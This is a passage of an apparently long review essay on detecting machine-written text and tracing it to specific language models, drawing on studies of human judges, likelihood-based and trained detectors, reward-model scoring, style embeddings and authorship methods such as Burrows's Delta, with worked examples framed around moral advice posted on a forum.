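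### Agreement and suspicion

Readers also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had really written them. Garcia and colleagues asked participants whether they accepted each verdict and the reason for it, and found this pattern in all three types of scenario when they combined the results for both models. In the most personal dilemmas, though, participants agreed more with text-davinci-003's answers than with the human ones. The researchers explain the preference for answers attributed to people by loyalty to one's own group, and suggest that people may be reluctant to admit that they prefer a machine's judgement.

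The influence may also run the other way, with readers concluding that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. Participants gave both their opinion of an answer and their guess about who wrote it, and nobody told them the author. Similarly, the Swedish clinicians may have attributed answers to experts because they preferred those answers. To show that suspicion itself reduces agreement, researchers would have to vary what readers believe about who wrote a text while keeping the text the same.

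Length, typing mistakes and first-person words affected participants' guesses about who wrote an answer, but in the original answers they had no detectable effect on agreement. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* that style explains why people rate a model's moral answers so highly. The two are compatible if other aspects of style affect agreement. Spelling and length are crude measures of style, and a confident or compassionate tone could win agreement without changing either.

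### Readers with practice

Some people are very good at recognising machine writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o. One of the five, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well.

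The five experienced readers caught 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the human ones. The four other readers, who never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57 per cent and wrongly flagged about 52 per cent. They did barely better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The experienced readers then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, including some that o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong only once.

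The experienced readers most often cited vocabulary to explain their judgments, followed by sentence structure. They knew particular words that models overuse, whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. The inexperienced readers also attributed any text with a neutral tone to AI, so they mistook many human writers for machines. This suggests that balance may be an unreliable sign of machine-written advice, although journalists have professional reasons to sound neutral that a stranger on a forum does not.

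One of the five experts caught 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but only 17 per cent of o1-pro's, and none of those that o1-pro had written to avoid detection. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used both. The majority verdict was so accurate partly because the experts looked for different signs.

Five people are a small sample, and the researchers chose four of them because they resembled someone who had already done well. Articles also contain clues that moral advice usually lacks. An 85-word reply to a question about a brother's debt, for example, has no quotations and probably no invented people. One expert noticed the names that models give to invented people, and 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural.

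Aharoni and colleagues found no link between experience with chatbots and success at identifying GPT-4. But most of their participants seldom used chatbots, and experience was measured by how much they had talked to one in the past month. Russell's experts had used language models to write and edit, which probably teaches people more about a model's style than asking it everyday questions does. No one has shown that their skill at recognizing a model's writing carries over to moral advice, though it seems likely to help with longer answers.

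Even if expert readers' skill carried over completely to moral advice, some people would still be wrongly accused. On a forum where machines wrote 100 of every 1,000 replies, a reader as good as the average expert would flag 93 machine replies and about 30 human ones as machine-written, so about a quarter of the accusations would be false. A reader who is right about 65 per cent of single texts, and equally accurate on human and machine texts, would flag 65 machine replies and 315 human ones, so more than four-fifths of the accusations would be false.

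These results may not hold for newer models. Garcia and colleagues warn that theirs apply to one generation and call for tests on more recent systems. It is hard to predict whether readers would do better or worse. In Garcia and colleagues' study, readers recognised the more advanced of the two models more easily. Russell and colleagues found that their experts were less confident when judging articles by o1-pro, but the majority verdict still correctly identified 29 of the 30 articles the model wrote without special instructions.

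## How software detects machine-written text

Detection software can use evidence that readers can't, such as the probability a language model assigns to each word. Some programs measure how predictable a text is, and others are trained on labelled examples. Of two newer kinds, one predicts how much human raters would like the text, and the other compares its style with known machine writing.

### How predictable the words are

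The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and record the probability the model gave to each word, given the words before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the text's log-probability, which tends to be higher for machine-written text because models choose probable words. But it also depends on the subject, so a letter about an unusual family quarrel will have a low log-probability whoever wrote it.

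Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method, corrects for this by asking how the text compares with what the model would have expected at the same points:

score = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

The expected value and the standard deviation describe what would happen if the model drew each word at random from its own probabilities, without changing the preceding words. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

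Suppose that at each of the four words in "Talk to him first", the scoring model gives the most likely word a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, and two others 1/8 each. In base-2 logarithms, these are −1, −2, −3 and −3. A word drawn at random with these probabilities has an expected log-probability of −1.75, so four words have an expected total of −7, with a standard deviation of 1.66. If every word in the sentence is the most likely one, the total is −4, which is 3 above the expected total, so the score is 3/1.66, or about 1.8. A person might have written "Corner him at breakfast" instead. If the model ranks those words third, first, second and fourth, the total is −9 and the score is about −1.2.

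Binoculars uses two models. It measures surprise, which is minus the log-probability, and divides one average by another:

ratio = first model's average surprise at the text / second model's expected surprise at words drawn from the first

Here a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Suppose the second model gives each of the four candidates a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is always 2 bits. "Talk to him first" averages 1 bit of surprise under the first model, for a ratio of 0.5. "Corner him at breakfast" averages 2.25 bits, for a ratio of about 1.13.

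Four words are far too few to judge by, because even a sentence drawn at random from the scoring model would consist entirely of the model's most probable words one time in 16. Text drawn this way has an average Fast-DetectGPT score of zero by construction, so machine text stands out only if its source produces probable words more often than random draws from the scoring model would.

Preference tuning can raise a text's detection score because it narrows the model's output. Suppose tuning squares each word's probability and rescales the results, as a bias towards typical answers could. The most likely word's probability rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and the expected log-probability rises from −1.75 to −1.36 per word. Over four words, this produces an average score of 0.9. The score grows with the square root of the length, so it averages 4.3 over 85 words, about the length of a short forum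 reply. Real scores follow this pattern less closely because the detector uses a different model from the one that wrote the text and usually doesn't have the prompt.

There is also evidence that instruction-tuned models tend toward similar wording. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests six likelihood-based detection methods with the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. The tuned version detected machine text better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although the texts came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. With Llama 3.2, switching to the tuned version raised the plain log-probability method's combined score from 66 to 77 out of 100.

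These methods detect text from some models much better than text from others. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) reports the AUROC and the share of machine-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Source of text | Fast-DetectGPT: AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT: caught | Binoculars: AUROC | Binoculars: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.947 | 52% | 0.947 | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.969 | 70% | 0.992 | 97% |
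| PaLM | 0.953 | 66% | 0.945 | 91% |
| Claude Instant | 0.584 | 4% | 0.877 | 38% |

The two methods have the same AUROC on ChatGPT's text, but Binoculars detects far more of it at the strict cut-off. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would wrongly flag half of all human writers, so it is a poor measure of performance at the cut-offs a careful user would choose.

All four of those models date from 2023, and results on later ones are often worse. In *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.67 on news articles by six models, and 0.60 on GPT-4o's. It scored 0.73 on ChatGPT's articles, whereas *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) had reported 0.99 for the same method on GPT-3.5 Turbo articles modelled on the same news collection. Differences in prompts, text lengths or scoring models could explain the gap, and any of these could also differ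 when someone runs the software on a forum. The simplest likelihood scores also do badly on newer models. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports that they have average F1 scores of only 34 to 44 per cent on text by DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. F1 combines the share of machine-written texts that are caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written.

### Classifiers trained on examples

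To build a trained classifier, developers give a neural network many texts known to be written by humans or machines and adjust it until it labels them correctly, without specifying which features to use. The network then gives any new text a score.

ChatGPT-Detector, an open classifier, was trained on answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. Lee and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.998 on new answers of the same kind and 0.967 when Claude 3 had written the machine answers. On short stories by Claude 3, its AUROC fell to 0.241. A value this far below 0.5 means the classifier usually ranked the human stories as more machine-like than Claude's, so the patterns it had learned from question answering were misleading in fiction.

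Commercial detectors, of which GPTZero and Pangram are the best known, try to avoid this with broader training data. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) describes GPTZero as a trained detector that uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the words are, and "burstiness", which measures how much the sentences vary. Pangram's developers describe their detector as a neural network trained on human documents and machine-written counterparts on the same subjects. They search for human documents that the network wrongly flags as machine-written and add these to the training data, which should lower its false positive rate.

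Anand and colleagues independently tested Pangram and GPTZero on continuations they collected from base and tuned models. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' continuations and only 9.2 per cent of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. In a later part of the study, Pangram flagged at least 95.6 per cent of the text from each of 11 tuned models. The detector companies provided their software for free, but that seems unlikely to have affected the results. The more important limitation is that the 11 models were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these error rates may not hold for the models behind today's chatbots.

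Pangram missed about nine in ten of the base models' texts, from which Anand and colleagues had already removed any that were obviously broken. Pangram and GPTZero therefore seem to detect the style of a finished assistant, which is what most of their customers need. If someone used a base model instead, the text would probably go undetected.

A classifier can still tell base-model text from human writing if its developers include some base-model text in the training data. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained on text from eight versions of OLMo 3 7B, including the base model. It classified about 97.3 per cent of the texts correctly for the base version and 100 per cent for the version tuned with DPO. The paper concludes that tuning makes text consistently easier to detect, but the difference is tiny. It amounts to four errors if the test for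 each version used a quarter of the 600 texts collected.

A chatbot's opinion on whether a machine wrote a text is of very little use without careful preparation. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that models with fewer than two billion parameters were close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.63, while Llama 2 13B reached almost 0.90 when it reasoned step by step. The benchmark had to correct for models' tendency to favour one verdict whatever the text, which it attributes to RLHF. In another team's test, Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.50 when simply asked to classify Reddit comments, and giving it 16 labelled examples made no difference.

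### Reward models as detectors

If preference tuning trains models to write what raters like, the models' text should score higher than human text on a reward model, a program that predicts raters' choices. Lee and colleagues tested this with a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human preferences. Without training it further, they used its scores to separate GPT-4's text from human text.

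The reward model tended to score machine text higher than human text, but not reliably enough to make a good detector. Its AUROC on short stories was 0.928, better than plain log-probability (0.855) but below Fast-DetectGPT (0.961). Across stories, news and biomedical answers it was 0.79, which implies an average of about 0.72 for the last two. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the reward model detected only 17 per cent of GPT-4's texts.

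Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further to create ReMoDetect. They trained it to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions, while limiting how far its scores could move on the old preference data. They also had Llama 3 rephrase half the sentences in each human answer, and trained the model to rank these mixed answers between the human and ChatGPT ones. The AUROC on GPT-4's text rose to 0.979, and the share caught at the strict cut-off rose to 77 per cent. ReMoDetect also needed less text than other detectors. On text from Claude 3 Opus, it reached an AUROC of 0.941 with 60 words, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.918 with 210.

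One example is a story about a teenager who can see how dangerous people are. A human writer's version, which mentions a best friend who killed his family, scored −6.01. GPT-4 Turbo's version, in which the teenager learns that "people are complex and multi-dimensional", scored 4.91. A reply about a brother's debt could easily include a similarly tidy moral.

ReMoDetect's results are weaker evidence that preference training leaves a fingerprint than the results for the untouched reward model. The researchers trained ReMoDetect to separate ChatGPT's answers from people's, so it could use any difference between them, whatever the cause. It also detected text from a version of OLMo that had imitation training but no preference tuning, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues suggest that the example answers used in imitation training already reflect human preferences. That is plausible,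 but it means that ReMoDetect's results cannot be used to separate the effects of the two stages.

Liu and colleagues later tested the same idea on a larger benchmark, with text by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. They added a detector of their own that needs no reward model. Rearranging the usual formula for the best possible tuned model gives the reward:

reward = β × log(tuned model's probability / base model's probability) + a constant

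Anyone with both the tuned and base versions of an open model can divide a text's probability under the tuned version by its probability under the base version and treat the ratio as a reward. Juzek and Ward found that a tuned Llama model used "underscore" about 29 times as often as its base version. If the word were also 29 times as probable under the tuned version at some point in a text, it would add log 29, or about 3.4, to the natural logarithm of the ratio.

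| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model, untouched | 0.704 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.904 |
| GRM reward model (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.506 |
| GRM reward model (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.462 |
| Tuned/base ratio (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.972 |
| Tuned/base ratio (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.866 |
| Tuned/base ratio (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 0.748 |

The replication modestly confirms the original finding for the OpenAssistant model, but not for the two newer reward models, which did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues had found higher scores for machine text with three other reward models, though only on stories. Preference-tuned text therefore does not always outscore human text. Reward models are trained to compare answers to a request, so their scores may mean little for a news article or a review. They are also trained on ratings from different people, who may not all like ChatGPT's style.

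The ratio works much better with Llama, but comparing a base model with a finished one cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. Liu and colleagues treat all the training in between as a series of steps towards higher reward, yet the first step is usually imitation, which does not optimise such a reward. Calculating the ratio between the versions before and after DPO would be a fairer test. The best cut-off also shifts with length, because the logarithms add up over the whole text, so one that suits long articles may fail on short replies.

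### Comparing styles

Some detectors use methods from the study of human authorship. Researchers train a network on large collections of online writing whose authors are known. The network learns to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a style embedding, so that texts by the same person get similar numbers even when their subjects differ. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) uses such a network in a detector called StyleDetect. A user gives StyleDetect about 100 examples of machine-written text, and it scores a new text by how closely the style matches the examples.

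The researchers tested StyleDetect on replies to Reddit comments, most of them well under 100 words, and matched the machine's replies to human lengths. StyleDetect's AUROC was 0.97 and 0.98 in two sets of tests. On the same texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.65 and 0.71, and Binoculars 0.66 and 0.79. The comparison favours StyleDetect, because only it had examples of the models' writing. To check how much the examples mattered, the researchers gave the same 100 examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. It scored only 0.67 and 0.73, so most of StyleDetect's advantage came from style.

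Researchers also tried to disguise the machine's text in several ways. One attempt cut Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.35, but StyleDetect's never fell below 0.87. The researchers then built their own method, which defeated every detector they tried when each had only one short text to judge. Given more texts from the same source, the detectors could again tell machine from human. More samples also helped with undisguised blog posts by three newer models, where the best detector's score rose from 0.907 with one post to 0.9998 with five.

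Those last figures, and the ones in the next table, use a measure that Rivera Soto and colleagues call AUROC(1). Unlike ordinary AUROC, it covers only cut-offs at which the detector wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of human texts. The published values fit the usual scale for such measures, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On that scale, a score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half of the machine texts, averaged over those cut-offs, and 0.92 means about 84 per cent.

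The table shows what happened when the 100 examples came from one model and the Reddit replies from another.

| Source of the replies | Examples from Qwen3-8B | Examples from Qwen3-14B | Examples from Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Scores average 0.87 when the examples and the replies come from the same model and 0.83 when they don't. Examples from Mistral-Nemo, made by a French company, work nearly as well on the Chinese Qwen models as Qwen's own. This is good evidence that finished models from different developers share a style. But the sample is only three models, two of them are Qwen models, and none is a base model. The shared style could come from preference tuning, from imitating similar example answers, or from something earlier in training.

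### One model at three stages of training

Xu and Zubiaga compared the training stages on two tasks by testing detectors on text from Llama-7B before tuning, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. For question answering, they trained the model themselves on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. For instruction following, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained. They then tested how well GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT could tell 100 texts from each version apart from 100 human ones. The table shows the AUROCs.

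| Task and detector | Base | After imitation | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering: Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering: GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Instruction following: Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following: GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect. Their instruction-following results support this, and PPO improved both detectors' performance there as much as imitation did. With 100 texts on each side, the standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.04, so the overall rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. In question answering, however, PPO made the text harder for both detectors to identify. Each decline is at most about two standard errors, so the safest reading is that PPO did not help detection there.

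Part of the rise in detection on instruction-following tasks comes from length. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model wrote "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." After imitation it also mentioned acidity and compost, and after PPO it added watering and sunlight. On average, outputs were about three times as long after imitation and even longer after PPO. Both detectors did better on longer texts, especially GPTZero, which doesn't accept texts under 150 characters. Xu and Zubiaga did not compare the three versions at equal length, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to length.

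Repetition is the other cause they propose. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model's output to 0.24 after imitation and 0.18 after PPO. But longer outputs contain more repeated phrases anyway, so this measure partly double-counts length. Their measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.06 to 0.09 with imitation and then fell to 0.07, which suggests PPO did not make the model's answers more alike in content.

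The human texts also complicate the comparison. For question answering, they were Stack Exchange answers, often with computer code. For instruction following, they were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the model answered everyday requests, such as how to play badminton. A detector could have distinguished the human texts from the model's partly by subject. This would affect how high the scores were more than how much they rose, since the human texts were the same at every stage.

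The two tasks also used different training data, which may explain their different results. In question answering, the model imitated answers on Stack Exchange and learned its preferences from users' votes. In instruction following, it imitated answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and learned its preferences from ratings by other language models instead of people. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that exposure to so much machine-written text made the second model easier to detect. If so, a detectable style passes from one model to another through training data, and reinforcement learning from human preferences need not produce it. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits the evidence that tuned models pick up much of their style by imitation.

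### What to expect with moral advice

None of the tests described here used moral advice. The Reddit replies come closest to the woman's situation because they are short, informal and written in response to someone. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.79 on them, no better than the roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for human readers of moral answers, so she would gain little by pasting an 85-word reply into either program. StyleDetect did far better, but somebody would first have to collect examples of machine-written advice for comparison.

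Replies by skilled writers would probably be harder to tell from machine text. The biomedical answers in the tests by Lee and colleagues are a useful guide because experts wrote the human ones in response to questions. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Fast-DetectGPT detected 44 per cent of GPT-4's stories but only 18 per cent of its biomedical answers, while ReMoDetect detected 82 and 70 per cent. The reward model without further training also separated human and machine text less clearly in biomedical answers than in stories or essays. Lee and colleagues suspect that developers tune models less on expert subjects. Another reason may be that experts, like advice columnists, already write the clear, orderly prose that raters reward.

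Reward models might still detect machine-written advice even though readers failed to. In a study by Howe and colleagues, participants tended to rate GPT-4's answers above the columnists' but could not tell which was which. A program that attributed the better-liked answer to the machine would have done better than they did. But it would need both answers to the same question. On a forum with one reply, it would be most likely to mistake the kindest and best-organised people for machines. Researchers could measure how often that happens by running all four kinds of detector on equally long answers by columnists and models to the same letters.

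## How a text is traced to a particular model

If the woman on the forum becomes convinced that a machine wrote the reply about her brother's debt, she may want to know which model it was. Attribution usually involves comparing the text with writing samples from a list of candidates and picking the candidate whose samples it most resembles. This is easier than detection in one respect, because a researcher can put her question to every well-known chatbot as often as necessary, but can't collect samples from every person who might have answered her.

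A detector can classify a text as human-written, but an ordinary attribution program can only return a name from its list of candidates. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) distinguishes attribution from verification, in which an analyst decides whether one named candidate wrote a text. Verification is more suitable when the list is incomplete.

### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows, a pioneer of computational stylistics, introduced a popular method of attribution in 2001. The analyst counts common words, mostly ones like "the" and "but", and standardises each word's rate by subtracting its average across the whole collection and dividing by its standard deviation. Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardised rates of two texts:

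Delta = average over all words of |z in text 1 − z in text 2|, where z = (rate − average rate) / standard deviation

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. The table shows invented rates for three words, per 1,000 words of text, but real analyses use many more words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 55 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
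| "you" | 30 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| "but" | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The disputed text's standardised rates are 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Model A's are −0.5, 0 and −1, so the differences are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average to a Delta of 0.5. Model B's are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the differences are 0, 0.5 and 2, and Delta is 0.83. The lower Delta makes Model A the closer match. Without standardising, the average difference would be 5 words per thousand for Model A and 3 for Model B, making Model B the closer match. Standardising changes the result because "but" varies little between writers, so a gap of 4 per thousand in "but" counts for more than a gap of 10 in "the".

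Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes a test of Delta on hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a Delta of 0.92 from ChatGPT's whole collection and 1.49 from Gemini's. For a random tenth of Gemini's texts, the figures were 0.84 from Gemini's collection and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each sample seems to have been part of its own model's collection, which lowers the Delta between them, but removing the overlap would raise 0.92 only to about 1.02. ChatGPT also wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse, but this difference would not help trace advice about a family debt.

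These samples pooled many texts, and Delta is much less reliable on one short reply. In an 85-word reply, a single "but" raises the word's rate from 0 to almost 12 per thousand, which is nearly six standard deviations in the example above.

### Learned representations of style

Style embeddings, such as the one StyleDetect uses, replace the list of words with features that a neural network learns. But people tend to write about the same things repeatedly, so a network trained to recognise authors may learn their subjects instead of their style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that completely separating the two may be impossible.

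Wang describes an experiment with parallel Bible translations that shows how heavily a classifier can rely on content instead of style. When the content of the training passages indicated the right answer, a classifier scored 94.9 per cent on similar passages but only 55.3 per cent on passages whose content didn't help, where guessing would score 50. A classifier trained on passages whose content gave no clues scored about 87 per cent on both tests. Researchers who study chatbots can avoid much of this problem by giving every model the same requests.

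### Telling five chatbots apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used this design with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained a neural network on 10,000 and tested it on the rest. The network identified the right chatbot 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

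To find out which features of the texts the network relied on, they then altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They did the same with four smaller instruction-tuned models and, separately, with the base versions of those four. Guessing would score 25 per cent in each group. The table shows the percentage of texts attributed correctly.

| What the classifier saw | Five chatbots | Four tuned models | Their base versions |
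|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Much of what identifies a model is its choice of words, since putting them in random order lowers the classifier's accuracy only slightly. Even a simple program that counted single words and two-word phrases identified which of the five chatbots had written a text 85.5 per cent of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Some of these habits depend on the request. Claude often wrote "based on the text" when a user had supplied a text, but the woman on the forum had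 not supplied one.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording for identifying the model. But a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, so the classifier may have recognised how a model organises an answer. Accuracy fell much further with summaries, which lose most of that organisation. Because the researchers trained new classifiers on the reworded texts, the results don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary answers could identify which model wrote a reworded one.

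The base models were also fairly easy to tell apart, so preference tuning can't be the only source of a model's individual habits. It is unclear how much tuning adds, because the base models continued web pages while the tuned models answered requests. Its contribution is clearest in formatting, which identified the tuned models far better than the base ones.

Short answers were less of a problem for the classifier than Delta's weakness with them would suggest. When Sun and colleagues told the four tuned models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier still identified which model wrote 93 per cent of the answers.

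None of these tests singled out advice, but *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) included 40 requests for arguments or recommendations. It tested one model from each of eight families, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A classifier trained on other sets of requests attributed 95.3 per cent of the answers to the correct model, but only 35.9 per cent when the models had to rewrite a given passage. That makes sense, because weighing a situation leaves much more freedom in what to mention and how to arrange it than rewriting a passage does. The advice result is promising, but it rests on 320 answers, which were not limited to the length of a forum reply.

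Across all requests, accuracy was 81.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. It fell to 55.9 per cent after another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed all punctuation and formatting. When only 50 words of these altered answers were available, accuracy was between 22 and 27 per cent.

### How models can be both alike and distinct

Chatbots are easy to tell apart even though other researchers complain that they all give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar they were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time,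 the models mostly chose a river.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Using the original study's data, they found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they think alike, though 0.82 is stronger.

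Some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer and colleagues examined time metaphors from the original study and found a river in 90 per cent of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected comparable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

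Even if models converged strongly, their texts could still be attributed accurately. Suppose two models always give the same advice, but each of 25 small habits appears in 60 per cent of one model's replies and 40 per cent of the other's. A single habit would identify the model only 60 per cent of the time. If the habits were independent, going by the majority of the 25 would be right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 habits this would rise to 98 per cent. Real habits overlap, so a classifier would need more of them, but it can use thousands of words and phrases.

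Modarres and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They represented each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted the average of the eight models' answers to the same request. This removed what the answers had in common, and accuracy rose from 66 to 84 per cent. The woman's question is public, so a researcher could try something similar by putting it to every candidate model, but would not know what instructions the stranger had added.

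Features that help with detection may therefore be useless for attribution. For example, balance can't be used to tell whether a reply came from OpenAI's model or Anthropic's, because both companies ask their models for it. A trivial preference for the word "certainly" might be enough to tell them apart.

### How one model inherits another's manner

Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. OLMo 3's developers used this method. Since the student learns to predict the teacher's answers word by word, it picks up the teacher's usual openings and sentence patterns along with the content.

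Sun and colleagues showed that training on another model's answers can make two models harder or easier to tell apart. When they trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. Both experiments used only imitation, so a recognisable style can pass from one model to another without preference tuning of the model that learns it.

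A model trained on another model's output can keep traces of that "teacher" even after further training. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that such "students" copy their teachers' sequences of parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a private conversation with"). Shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide to the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used part-of-speech sequences to examine 12 public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten possible teachers for all 12 models, and correctly ruled it out for the two base models from which the students had been made. In separate tests, traces of the teacher also survived preference tuning.

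This method compares many answers from the student with the candidate teachers' answers to the same requests, so it could not identify the teacher of the model that wrote a single forum reply. Failing to find a teacher is also weak evidence that there was none, because Jang and colleagues found that further imitation training could make an earlier teacher unrecoverable. Accuracy also fell sharply when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher.

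Because models can inherit habits from the models they learn from, a text with ChatGPT's habits may come from ChatGPT or from any model that learned from it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) suggests that most leading models may already have learned from one another, though it offers this as a reason for caution and did not measure it. But inheritance is rarely complete. Modarres and colleagues could tell three student models from their teachers 75, 78 and 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

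### What attribution could reveal about moral advice

Suppose a researcher attributes a long series of the stranger's replies to Claude. Anthropic's constitution would then help explain why the replies are tactful and seldom take sides on hot-button issues. If they came from one of OpenAI's models, the researcher would read the Model Spec instead. The researcher has to know the model to check whether a reply followed the company's published policy.

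The researcher would also need to know the version, because companies revise their policies and retrain their models. Versions are harder to tell apart than companies. The classifier built by Modarres and colleagues correctly distinguished two releases of DeepSeek-V4 only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model may also inherit another company's policies through its training data. OLMo 3's advice, for example, may reflect OpenAI's policies because some of the example answers it was trained on came from GPT-4.1.

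If the stranger had asked the model for a one-sided reply, the reply might still contain the model's usual phrases, but the developer's policy on balanced replies would explain little about its verdict. Instructions can also weaken the evidence for attribution, which *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes as sensitive to the prompt and the generation settings.

Attribution identifies the model used to write a text, but not who prompted it or why. A kind stranger who wanted help with wording and a campaigner posting hundreds of replies could both use Claude, and their texts might contain the same habits. Evidence of the user's identity and purpose would have to come from other sources, such as the account's history or the company's records.

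### When the real author is not on the list

Mosteller and Wallace could reasonably assume that Hamilton or Madison had written each disputed Federalist essay. But a forum reply could come from a new model, an obscure one or a person, and a program that must choose from a list will pick a name even when the true source isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training data, it attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

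Such a program can also look confident when it should not. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) converts Delta scores into probabilities with this formula:

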